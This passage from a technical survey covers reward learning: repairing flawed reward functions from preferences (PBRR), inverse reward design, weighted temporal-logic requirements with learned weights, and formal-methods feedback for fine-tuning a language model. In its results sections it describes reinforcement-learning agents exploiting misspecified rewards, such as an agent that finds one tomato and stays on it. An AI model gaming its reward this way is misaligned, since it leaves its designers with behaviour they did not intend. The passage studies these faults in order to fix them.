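### Simulated labels and their cost

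A program supplied all the labels in the experiments, drawing them at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities under the true reward. It compared whole runs, except in the insulin task, where the researchers cut each 20-day run of 5,760 steps into three pieces. They also discounted later rewards by 1% per step, which puts 99% of the weight on the first 460 of the 1,920 steps in a piece. The insulin labels therefore depend almost entirely on the first day and a half of each piece, which lasts nearly a week.

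Each round used 361 labels for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. The 6,241 labels would take five to nine hours at the usual three to five seconds per answer, but that pace comes from comparing clips of one or two seconds, and nobody could compare two 192-step pandemic policies that quickly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this many labels from experts would be prohibitively expensive.

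People might not have to make all 6,241 pandemic comparisons, though. The comparisons involve only 158 runs, which a standard sorting method can order with at most 1,009 comparisons. A program could then derive the other labels from the order. But one wrong answer would affect many derived labels, and the paper doesn't test this approach.

### Results on the four tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare PBRR with five alternatives. The first is the 2017 method, which learns a reward from scratch, with runs of the reference policy added to the initial data. The second is the residual model, which learns a correction with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The third uses no labels and trains on the flawed reward with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The fourth combines this penalty with a reward learned from scratch, and the fifth combines it with a residual correction.

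After two rounds of labels, PBRR performed substantially better than all the alternatives on the tomato (722 labels), insulin (3,042 labels) and pandemic (12,482 labels) tasks. In traffic control, it only matched the method that learns from scratch. The agents it trained did better than the reference policy on all four tasks.

The main comparison averages three runs per method, which is very few for methods whose results vary this much. The researchers later added six more runs, although most of these covered fewer rounds. With nine runs, PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round on three tasks, but not in traffic control. That standard is easy to meet, because each extra round is another chance for a difference to appear. More convincingly, PBRR's average over the middle five runs was at least as high as every alternative's from the second round onwards on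 all four tasks.

Learning the reward from scratch failed on the tomato task. The 1,800 labels included many pairs in which the better run visited more tomatoes, so the reward model learned to reward every step onto a tomato square, whereas the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. As a result, the agent found one tomato and stayed there. The specified reward was badly wrong about the sprinkler, but it didn't reward repeat visits.

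PBRR's loss and its comparisons with the reference policy both contributed to the results. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, PBRR was less stable and scored lower on all four tasks. Removing only one of the two penalties changed results only on the pandemic and insulin tasks. The residual model with PBRR's loss matched PBRR only in traffic control, so the comparisons also matter. When half the labels compared two runs of the same agent, early results were worse on the tomato and pandemic tasks, but the pandemic results eventually surpassed those of unmodified PBRR.

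### How good the inputs have to be

The method can work even with a poor reference policy. Using a randomly initialised network as the reference policy left performance largely unchanged, because even aimless runs contrast with those of an agent that exploits the flawed reward. On a real robot, however, recording random behaviour may be unsafe.

The specified reward has to contain some useful information. When the researchers replaced it with a random network in the tomato puzzle, PBRR didn't reach near-optimal performance, and they suggest learning from scratch in such cases. They also tried rewards that were too strict. One penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes, and PBRR needed more labels to repair it. Another left out the reward for speed in the traffic task, and one round of labels was enough. Their pandemic example is less informative about overly strict rewards because it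 made the penalty for critical cases 20 times smaller, which makes a reward too generous by the paper's own definition.

The researchers tested noisier labels only in the tomato puzzle, where the added noise made the results worse. They halved the effective difference between runs, so a label that would have had a 90% chance of being right had only a 75% chance.

The repaired rewards also worked for training new agents in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, however, the new agents' performance eventually fell when they trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair.

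### What the theorems leave uncovered

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee, one of which is a bound on cumulative regret, the total return lost over T rounds because the compared policies weren't optimal. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows in proportion to √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average loss per round that the bound allows. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

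The bound also requires the program to check, before each comparison, whether comparing the agent with the reference policy would reveal enough. If it wouldn't, the program must instead compare the two plausible policies whose difference is most uncertain. In the example with four routes, this could lead the robot to try the loading bay. Finding such pairs is intractable for the neural networks in the experiments, so the tested version skips the check and always compares the agent with the reference policy, which means the regret bounds don't apply to it.

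The researchers ran the full algorithm on three random problems with six states and three actions, small enough for a program to list all 729 policies. Over the second half of 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T. They had to set the margin for ruling out policies far below the theorem's value, because that value would never have ruled out any.

For the version without the check, a separate theorem shows that if training produces the same policy in two consecutive rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people judge by regret and never make mistakes, that the program fits the reward on the same assumption, that the comparisons include every run either policy could produce, and that the repaired reward agrees with every label.

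A policy that is optimal for the repaired reward has zero regret under it, so none of its runs has more regret than any run of the reference policy. Because the repaired reward is consistent with every label, this also holds for regret under the true reward.

The paper describes its experiments as covered by this theorem, but the simulated labels were drawn at random, with probabilities that depended on total reward. If nothing in the environment is random, total reward and regret rank whole runs with the same start and end in the same order, but the labels would still contain errors. The guarantee is also modest. A robot that always takes the main corridor satisfies it without ever discovering the loading bay, and a policy that is at least as good as a randomly initialised reference policy can still perform poorly.

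### Why residual models worked on robots but not here

Cao and colleagues trained a robot arm to press a button every time, even when the specified reward was reversed. In the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the same kind of model did poorly with rewards that look much more sensible. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Robot arm with reversed reward | Reward repair tasks |
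|---|---|---|
| Fault in the specified reward | Reversed everywhere | High reward for a particular unwanted behaviour |
| First labels | Early in training | After full training on the flawed reward |
| What the teacher compares | Segments of 50 steps | Whole runs of 100 to 300 steps, or pieces of 1,920 |
| Label budget | 50 at a time, 5,000 in total | 361 to 6,241 per round |
| Inputs to the correction | State, action and specified reward | State, action and next state |

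Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the robot rewards led the agent to make progress towards the goal, which gave the teacher useful behaviour to compare. This explanation fits the ordinary robot rewards, such as the distance from hand to button, but it can't explain the reversed one, because an agent trained on the reversed reward alone learned nothing useful.

The timing of the labels better explains the reversed reward. The robot arm received new labels every 5,000 steps, so the reward began to change before the agent had settled on moving away from the button. In the tomato puzzle, the agent trained for about 100,000 steps on the flawed reward before anyone compared its runs, and by then it had learned to head straight for the sprinkler.

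Comparing such runs can't reveal the fault. If two runs both end at the sprinkler, it contributes about the same reward to each, and this cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. The runs differed mainly in how many of the three tomatoes near the sprinkler they passed on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward around those tomatoes, which further rewarded the agent for staying in that part of the grid. More labels didn't help, because they all concerned the same few squares. PBRR avoids this by including runs that never go near the sprinkler.

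The correction was also easier to learn on the robot, because the network received the value of the specified reward as an input. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't mention this input when describing the residual baseline. They limited the correction to between −1 and 1 per step, as in the original, but they don't mention rescaling the specified reward. If the specified reward exceeds the true one by more than 1 point per step, a correction within those limits can't cancel the error.

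Neither paper tests PBRR on the robot-arm tasks, so the effect of each difference is uncertain. The results suggest checking whether an agent trained on the specified reward still behaves in varied ways. If it does, people can compare its runs with each other, but if every run uses the same trick, they need runs from another source.

### Inverse reward design

PBRR relies on the specified reward wherever no label contradicts it. Suppose the delivery robot moves to a warehouse with forklift lanes, which the engineer never considered. The reward has no term for them, so the robot will drive through them whenever that saves time. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it. In the original warehouse, a penalty for driving through forklift lanes would have changed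 nothing, so its absence is no evidence that the engineer considers the lanes safe.

Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights w, and the designer wrote down weights w̃ for a training environment M. The probability that w is correct is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

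φ̃ stands for the average feature totals that an agent trained on w̃ produces in M, so wᵀφ̃ is how well that agent does if w is correct. P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward, and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without it, the formula would favour weights that give every behaviour a high score.

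Suppose there is a 50% chance that forklift lanes don't matter for the delivery robot and a 50% chance that driving through them loses 10 points. In a training warehouse without such lanes, every run scores the same either way, so the written reward is no evidence for either possibility and both stay at 50%. In the new warehouse, a route through the lanes earns 8 points if they don't matter and −2 if they do, while a detour earns 6 either way. The expected reward is 3 for the lanes and 6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

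If the probability that the lanes matter were only 10%, the expected reward for driving through them would be 7, and the robot would take the risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the method with risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to bad possibilities. A planner that maximizes the worst-case reward would choose the detour in both situations.

The calculation is difficult because Z(w) covers every reward the designer could have written, and computing Z(w) requires working out how an agent would behave under each one. One approximation uses a sample of possible rewards. Another trains an agent on the written reward, treats its behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and infers a reward from them.

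Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran two tests of the method, neither of which needed preference labels. The first used grid worlds where the designer had planned for grass, dirt and a target but not for lava. An agent that took the written reward literally drove through the lava, while their agent avoided it. In the second test, two sensors that had always agreed during training gave conflicting readings. The literal agent went to squares that only one sensor identified as the target, while their agent went to a square where both agreed.

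Inverse reward design fails if the written reward leads to bad behaviour in the training environment, as it does in all four repair tasks. In the traffic example, the program would treat the cars blocking the ramp as evidence that the designer wanted them there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rule out the method for their tasks for this reason. The method also requires a model of the training environment and a prior over possible rewards. Its caution can also be a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar may fail to deliver anything.

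Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) accepts any set of possible rewards whose probabilities a program can approximate, not only weighted sums. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, so no single formula has to work in all of them. The program then combines these rewards as independent evidence. Each reward must still lead to good behaviour in its own environment.

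Mechergui and Sreedharan, in *Expectation Alignment* (2024), look for the cause of a flawed reward in the designer's beliefs about the agent. For example, the engineer may have assumed that the delivery robot could never move faster than walking pace. Under that assumption, the robot could not race past people, so taking away a point for every second near a person would mainly encourage it to keep its distance. The method uses such possible misunderstandings to choose questions about what the designer originally wanted, but it needs a model of the designer's beliefs.

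## Keeping the requirements fixed and learning their weights from preferences

Reward repair is for written rewards that contain errors, but an engineer may instead trust the requirements and be unsure only how to rank the runs that meet them. For example, one warehouse may want the delivery robot to give people plenty of room, while another wants it to stop exactly at the shelf. This approach uses a formula to determine which runs are acceptable and people's comparisons to determine which of those is best.

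The separation matters most when people like something the rules forbid. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of drivers who would rather roll through a stop sign, which is illegal, than come to a full stop. A reward model trained only on these drivers' answers would learn to reward rolling through.

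### Weighted signal temporal logic

The robustness of runs A, B and C was the smaller of two margins, one for safety and one for reaching the shelf. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, attach a positive weight to each part of a formula and to each moment in time. Karagulle and colleagues use a simple version, which multiplies each part's score by its weight before taking the minimum or maximum:

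$$r(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2) = \min\bigl(w_1 r(\varphi_1),\ w_2 r(\varphi_2)\bigr), \qquad r(\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2) = \max\bigl(w_1 r(\varphi_1),\ w_2 r(\varphi_2)\bigr)$$

$$r(G\varphi) = \min_t\, w_t\, r(\varphi,t), \qquad r(F\varphi) = \max_t\, w_t\, r(\varphi,t)$$

With all weights at 1, this is ordinary robustness. Suppose the engineer gives safety a weight of 1 and the goal a weight of 4, and leaves the weights for individual moments at 1:

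| Run | Safety margin × 1 | Goal margin × 4 | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Run C, which gave people more room, now ranks above run A. Run B still fails under any positive weights, because its safety margin is −0.1 and its score is therefore at most −0.1 times the safety weight.

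The same holds for any formula. Multiplying a number by a positive weight never changes its sign. A minimum is positive only if all its parts are positive, and a maximum is positive if at least one part is, so positive weights don't affect the sign of either. The score is built from these steps, so its sign is the same as without weights. Every run that violates the formula scores below zero and every run that satisfies it with some margin scores above zero, so no weights can rank an unsafe run above a safe one. An ordinary weighted sum of the two margins doesn't guarantee this and can put B first.

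Weights on individual moments can express preferences about timing. If the formula "eventually at the shelf" has a weight of 2 for the first thirty seconds and 1 for the rest, a robot that arrives within those thirty seconds gets twice the goal score of one that stops at the same spot later.

Weights can also favour one of several permitted alternatives. In *Temporal Logic Guided Motion Primitives for Complex Manipulation Tasks with User Preferences* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022), a robot arm carrying a chemical to a rack may go through a region where people work or through free space. The user prefers the longer, safer route, and someone sets a weight by hand to represent that preference. Most people can't translate their preferences into such numbers, which is the reason to learn the weights from comparisons.

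### What a larger weight means

In the table, raising the goal's weight made the robot's clearance matter more, because a minimum depends only on its smallest term, and multiplying the goal margin by 4 makes it less likely to be the smallest. The effect is the opposite for runs that violate a requirement, since a larger weight makes a negative margin more negative.

Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this reversal. They first scale the weights to add up to 1. If a part of an "and" has weight p, they multiply its margin by 1 − p when the margin is positive and by p when it is negative. A higher weight then always means the requirement is more important.

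The choice matters when no run satisfies the whole formula. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a car that has to reach a goal within seven steps on a two-lane road, where it must either drive through a blocked area or leave its lane. The weights then determine which violation the car commits. For the delivery robot, suppose run D reaches the shelf but passes someone at 80 centimetres, while run E keeps its distance but stops 60 centimetres from the shelf, 10 too far:

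| Run | Safety margin | Goal margin | Simple form, weights 1 and 4 | Scaled form, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| D | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.16 |
| E | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.02 |

Both forms rank C above A. But in the simple form, the weights that favour giving people more room also rank D above E, so a robot that can't meet both requirements will pass too close to someone rather than stop short of the shelf. This problem won't show up in people's answers if they compare only acceptable runs.

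### Learning the weights at a stop sign and a crossing

In the driving study, the program searches for weights that give the preferred run in every pair the higher score. If no weights fit all the answers, it finds weights that fit as many as possible. Multiplying all the weights of an "and" by the same number changes every score by the same factor and doesn't affect their order, so the search can be limited to weights between 0 and 1.

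Karagulle and colleagues searched for weights in two ways. The first draws 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best set. The second replaces the minimum, the maximum and the count of correct pairs with smooth approximations, then adjusts the weights step by step from eleven different starting points.

Eight people aged 25 to 35 took part in the pilot study. In one scenario a simulated car approaches a stop sign, and in the other it approaches a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it. The researchers simulated 100 trajectories for each scenario, all obeying the traffic rule, and formed 50 pairs in which the two trajectories differed enough for a viewer to tell them apart. Each participant chose the better trajectory in every pair. The program learned a separate set of weights for each person from 35 pairs and predicted that person's choices in the other 15. The researchers repeated this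 with ten random splits.

The stop-sign rule needed special treatment because it requires a speed of exactly zero. Temporal logic expresses this as two conditions, that the speed v and its negative −v are both at least zero. The robustness is the smaller of these two values, which is never above zero, so even a perfect stop scores 0, and no weight can change that. The researchers replaced the condition with a variable that is plus infinity when the car has stopped and minus infinity otherwise, so the rest of the formula determines how cars that stop are ranked. The printed formula also requires that the speed never be negative, which a stopped car again satisfies with a margin of zero, so the program presumably treats that part differently too.

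The two baselines describe each trajectory by six numbers, which are its unweighted robustness and the strength of its variation in each of five frequency bands. One baseline fits a Bradley-Terry model to these numbers, and the other fits a support vector machine, a standard classifier. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method ordered the same way as the participant.

| Method | Stop sign, training pairs | Stop sign, new pairs | Pedestrian, training pairs | Pedestrian, new pairs |
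|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, random search | 81.2 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| Weighted formula, stepwise search | 80.2 | 72.4 | too slow | too slow |
| Bradley-Terry | 82.7 | 75.7 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Support vector machine | 78.9 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

With eight participants, the differences between the first method and the baselines are too small to rank them. Still, restricting the learner to one formula didn't make its predictions noticeably worse. In the stop sign scenario, participants answered the same questions twice, and all methods were less accurate for those who often changed their answers.

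The methods differed much more when one trajectory in a pair broke the rule. For one participant, the researchers paired 100 trajectories that violated the stop-sign rule with 100 that obeyed it. After training only on pairs in which both trajectories obeyed the rule, the Bradley-Terry model chose the lawful trajectory 40% of the time and the support vector machine 31%, both worse than guessing. Adding 50 of the pairs with a violation to the training data raised their scores on the remaining 50 to 87% and 100%, respectively. The weighted formula scored 100% both times, which its definition guarantees.

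Discarding every run with negative robustness and letting the Bradley-Terry model rank the rest would have been a simpler safeguard and done as well on this test, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. One advantage of the weighted formula is that existing planning tools can search for a trajectory with the highest score, so the planner can account for both the rule and the learned preferences.

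### Searching for the best weights exactly

Random search can't prove that the weights it finds are the best possible. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) turn the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which all constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, solvers for such problems can prove that a solution is the best possible. The whole-number variables record which part of each minimum or maximum determines the result.

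The obstacle is that weights multiply each other. The score for being at the shelf at second 40 is multiplied by the weight for that second and then by the weight for the goal, and a product of two unknowns isn't linear. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

$$\log(w_{goal}\cdot w_{40}\cdot m) = \log w_{goal} + \log w_{40} + \log m$$

The margin m is known from the recording, so the solver only has to find the logarithms of the weights. Larger numbers have larger logarithms, so taking logarithms doesn't change which part is smallest or largest.

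Negative margins have no logarithm, and the delivery robot's goal margin is negative for most of a successful run because the robot is still far from the shelf. These negative values can't affect the result, because "eventually" takes the maximum over time and a successful run has at least one positive value. The method therefore removes every part whose sign differs from that of the final score before taking logarithms. For runs that violate the formula, it keeps the negative parts, uses their absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum.

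In the first experiment, a simulated robot has to visit one of two regions and then a third, while avoiding a square in the middle. The researchers generated ten trajectories with random weights and grouped them into five pairs. They learned weights from one set of five preferences, then with one preference reversed, then with all five reversed, and planned a new trajectory each time. The three trajectories differed, which the researchers take as evidence that the method responds to small changes in preference. The difference also means that one mistaken answer out of five can change the robot's route. The experiment had no participants and didn't measure whether anyone would like the results.

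The second experiment replaces human preferences with the finishing order of Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula's five parts cover laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The program learned weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and used them to rank the cars in the 2025 race from their race data. The researchers ran the experiment with and without cars that didn't start or finish, and with a shorter formula that leaves out lap times. The table gives the percentage of pairs of cars that the program ranked in the correct order.

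| Formula | Cars | Training races, random search | Training races, exact method | 2025 race, random search | 2025 race, exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Finishers only | 86.7 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Full | All | 81.2 | 85.3 | 78.8 | 85.3 |
| Without lap times | Finishers only | 86.7 | 93.9 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Without lap times | All | 81.3 | 90.2 | 78.9 | 64.7 |

The exact method always fitted the training races better, but it did better on the new race in only one of four cases and much worse in another. Karagulle and colleagues attribute the worst result to overfitting to peculiarities of the training races, and suggest a stronger penalty on large weights or a more representative formula. The solver started from the best of 10,000 random sets of weights and stopped after four hours, so the exact method may not have found the best possible weights.

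The paper presents the learned weights as easy to interpret and reports that starting position was the most important part for cars that finished. It uses the simple form of weighting, where a larger weight inside an "and" makes a satisfied requirement matter less. It doesn't specify whether "most important" means the largest or the smallest weight.

### Why a few comparisons can be enough

The delivery robot has one weight for the goal and one for safety, and only the ratio of the goal weight to the safety weight affects the order of the runs. Run C scores higher than A when this ratio is above 2, so a person who prefers C rules out every ratio below 2. Suppose a run F has margins of 0.3 for both requirements. C scores higher than F only if the ratio is above 3, so if the same person prefers F to C, the two answers together place the ratio between 2 and 3. A neural network that learns a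 reward without a specification has thousands of parameters and first has to learn that people and shelves matter.

Real formulas can have many more weights. A sixty-second requirement checked ten times a second has about 600 weights for the individual moments. The driving study learned all the weights in its formulas, so it may have had more weights than its 35 training pairs. But however many weights there are, a run's score is one of its measured margins multiplied by some of them, which limits how the weights can rank the runs.

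Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) study this limit in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. One of their examples has two requirements joined by "and" and four runs that satisfy both, with margins of (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Four runs can be ranked in 24 ways, but trying every ratio of the two weights produces only six of them. For example, no weights rank the first run first and the last run second. The paper lists seven possible rankings, but two of those need contradictory ratios, and one ranking that works is missing.

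Joining two copies of the same formula with "or" doesn't change which runs pass, but giving each copy its own weights makes it possible to produce all 24 orders. Joining the copies with "and" adds just as many weights but no new orders. In a robot navigation task, the researchers found that a practical formula couldn't produce every order of one set of similar trajectories, although it could for another set at least as large. A formula may therefore be unable to produce some orders of the particular clips people compare, and the paper provides a test for this.

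The weights also cannot express a preference for two metres of clearance over four, because by definition a larger margin can never lower a run's score. To treat four metres as an unnecessary detour, the designer would have to add an upper limit on clearance to the formula.

The biggest drawback is that people can't teach the program about anything the formula leaves out. With one weight for each requirement, two runs with the same margins get the same score whatever the weights are, even if the robot sped past a worker in one run and slowed down in the other. Collecting more preferences for the slower pass wouldn't change this. A correction term could learn the preference, provided its network receives the robot's speed and distance to people.

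The engineer could add speed to the formula, but a requirement such as "never above 1 metre per second near people" would turn a preference into a prohibition. The Formula 1 experiment shows a way around this. One part of its formula requires a starting position of 20th or better, which every car in a field of 20 satisfies, but the margin still measures how good the starting position was. The delivery engineer could likewise require a speed below the robot's maximum. The margin would then measure how much slower the robot went, and people's answers would determine its weight.

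### When people prefer what the formula forbids

Suppose several viewers prefer run B to run A because B stopped closer to the shelf and passing a worker at 90 centimetres looked fine to them. No positive weights can rank B above A. The search therefore counts their answers as wrong under every set of weights it tries, and uses the remaining answers to choose a set. The viewers can't weaken the safety rule, whether they are careless about safety or right that the rule is too strict.

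The driving study didn't show how often this happens, because participants saw only lawful trajectories. If a designer includes violations, the program can easily list the answers that no weights could fit. Many such answers about the same situation would be a reason to recheck the formula, and someone would then have to decide whether the threshold or the viewers' judgement is wrong.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) rely on people's judgments of safety instead of a formula. People compare two clips of a simulated car race and say whether safety was the reason for their choice. The program gives preferences based on safety more weight when it fits the reward model. Using these reasons made the trained agent safer in the respects that people had named, but sometimes reduced its performance.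 Without a formula, nothing prevents the reward model from ranking a dangerous run first.

### Learning weights over given objectives

Other methods learn weights for a list of reward functions instead of the parts of a formula. People's comparisons set λ, which the designer of a fixed-weight sum has to choose before training. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) uses a weighted sum of a hand-written reward for the main task and rewards learned from demonstrations, with a Bradley-Terry model relating the weights to people's answers. It keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and trains the agent on their average. For each comparison, it picks the two recent runs of the agent for which either answer would rule out the most possible weights.

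In one test, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid has to use a fire extinguisher and escort six lost people to safety. The hand-written reward covers only the extinguisher. The reward for helping people comes from 50 demonstrations by an agent trained to do just that. A scripted teacher always prefers the run that saves more people and breaks ties by time at the extinguisher.

| Method | Comparisons | People saved (of 6) | Time steps at the extinguisher |
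|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| 2017 method | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

MORAL needed a fortieth as many comparisons as the 2017 method because it only had to learn how to balance two existing rewards. The 2017 method had no demonstrations and no hand-written reward, so this result shows how much that extra information helps, not which algorithm is better. With only 10 comparisons, MORAL's agent saved everyone but spent less time at the extinguisher. In a second environment, replacing 10% of the answers with random ones made the learned balance clearly worse.

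A weighted sum offers no guarantee like the one for run B, because enough reward from one objective can make up for any loss in another. Peschl and colleagues tested this in the second environment, a larger grid with vases that break if the agent steps on them. They used two rewards learned from demonstrators who disagreed about whether to help people or clean the floor but both avoided the vases. A scripted teacher then always preferred the run that broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, since no mixture of the two rewards favours breaking them. When the mixture also included a hand-written reward for deliveries, which ignores vases, agents broke more vases as that reward gained weight. Peschl and colleagues conclude that the mixture protects against bad preferences only if every reward in it leads to safe behaviour by itself.

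Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, do not assume that the objectives are known. Each teacher has different priorities, and the program learns a separate reward model from each one's comparisons. It then trains a set of policies that balance the teachers differently, and people choose among them, so the program never learns the balance from comparisons. On a simulated running robot, scripted teachers gave 3,900 answers each by default, although 260 each were enough for adequate policies. In a small test with human labels, two of the researchers gave 200 answers each. The tasks are too different from MORAL's for an exact comparison, but all of these numbers are far above MORAL's 25, as expected when the answers must also define the objectives.

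## Automatic checks and preference models in language model training

A language model is an agent, like the earlier ones that moved robots, cars or game characters. Its state is the text so far, each action adds a word or part of a word, and a trajectory is a complete response to a user's request (the prompt). Developers train these models on people's comparisons of responses, using the Bradley-Terry formula and a reward model that scores each response as a whole.

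A program can settle some of these comparisons by itself. Suppose a warehouse engineer asks for a Python function that computes the delivery robot's shortest route, with an explanation of at most 100 words. A program can run the function on test cases and count the words. It can't judge whether the explanation makes sense to a new colleague, so that part needs people or a reward model trained on their judgments.

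Automatic checks and reward models make different mistakes. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared them on responses from three language models to 250 maths problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. Each rule-based checker compares a response's final answer with a reference answer, and can reject a correct answer because its form differs, for example when it lists the same solutions in another order. The strictest checker accepted only 10% of the correct responses and the best one 68%, but none accepted more than 2% of the wrong ones. A reward model for mathematics accepted 92% of the correct responses and 46% of the wrong ones at a low threshold, and 62% and 18% at a higher one.

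### From written instructions to a formal ranking

The closest counterpart to the temporal logic methods for robots is Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*. They trained Llama2-7B, a small open language model, to write driving instructions that obey traffic rules. No person compares any responses. The procedure has five steps:

1. People write the traffic rules in linear temporal logic. They also build an automaton for each road layout, which records what can happen there, such as a light changing or a pedestrian appearing.
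2. The language model writes several sets of instructions for a task such as turning right at a traffic light. A second query rewrites the instructions using a fixed list of observations ("car from left") and four actions (stop, go straight, turn left, turn right).
3. A program converts each set of instructions into a controller, an automaton that picks the car's next action from what it observes.
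4. A model checker, a program that examines every possible course of events, tests the controller against each rule in the road automaton.
5. For every two responses to the same task, the program labels the one that satisfies more rules as preferred.

The last step yields up to m(m − 1)/2 pairs from m responses to a task, so ten responses give up to 45. Yang and colleagues collected about 3,000 pairs in all.

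Checking every course of events can reveal errors that a reader would miss. One of the rules is

$$G\bigl((\text{car from left} \vee \text{pedestrian at right}) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{turn right}\bigr)$$

where the arrow means "implies". The untrained model's instructions told the car to look left for traffic, then check for pedestrians on the right, and then turn. That sounds safe, but the model checker found a sequence in which a car arrives from the left during the check for pedestrians, and the controller turns anyway. After training, the instructions made the turn depend on both conditions at once.

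### Direct preference optimization

Yang and colleagues trained the language model on the ranked pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The usual procedure first fits a reward model r, then searches for a policy with a high reward that stays close to the original model. It maximises the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved, where β is a constant that the designer chooses. For a prompt x and a response y, this problem has a known solution:

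$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

π_ref is the original model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy therefore raises the probability of high-reward responses and lowers that of the rest. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is hard to compute because it covers every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula only uses the difference between two rewards, and the last term is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the probabilities the language model gives to the two responses:

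$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the other response, and σ is the logistic function. Before training, π equals π_ref, so the term in square brackets is 0, the predicted chance of the observed preference is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves the probability of the other. With β = 1, the predicted chance rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the same change raises the predicted chance to only 53%, so the model has to move much further from its starting point to fit the label.

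In this form, DPO uses only the order of the two responses. It treats a pair whose responses satisfy 15 and 5 rules the same as a pair whose responses satisfy 6 and 5. Every rule also has the same weight, so a response whose only violation is running a red light can rank above one that breaks two minor rules.

### What the driving model learned

The fine-tuned model's instructions satisfied about 90% of the 15 rules, up from 60%. The share rose both for training tasks and for tasks that Yang and colleagues had held back. They also ran the controllers in Carla, a driving simulator. The five rules they checked on the recorded runs all held more often after training.

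The satisfaction rate doesn't measure how well the car drives. Most of the 15 rules forbid a manoeuvre or require a stop, and only three require the car to move eventually. By the rules as printed, a car that never moves satisfies the other 12, or 80%, which is more than the original model achieved. The published examples include turns, so the model evidently didn't learn to stay still, but counting satisfied rules does little to discourage that.

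Whether instructions pass also depends on the road automaton. The original left-turn instructions had the car wait for a green arrow and for oncoming traffic to clear. The fine-tuned version requires only the green arrow, yet it passed every rule, including one that forbids turning while a car approaches from the left. It can satisfy that rule without a check for other cars only if the automaton has no state with both a green arrow and a car from the left. On a real road, a driver who runs a red light would create that state. Yang and colleagues prove that a verified controller obeys the rules in the real system if the automaton includes every change the real system allows, a condition that is hard to guarantee for traffic.

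The experiment did not include training on human comparisons, so it doesn't show how many of them the 3,000 automatic labels would replace. The method also cannot learn that one lawful set of instructions is clearer than another.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

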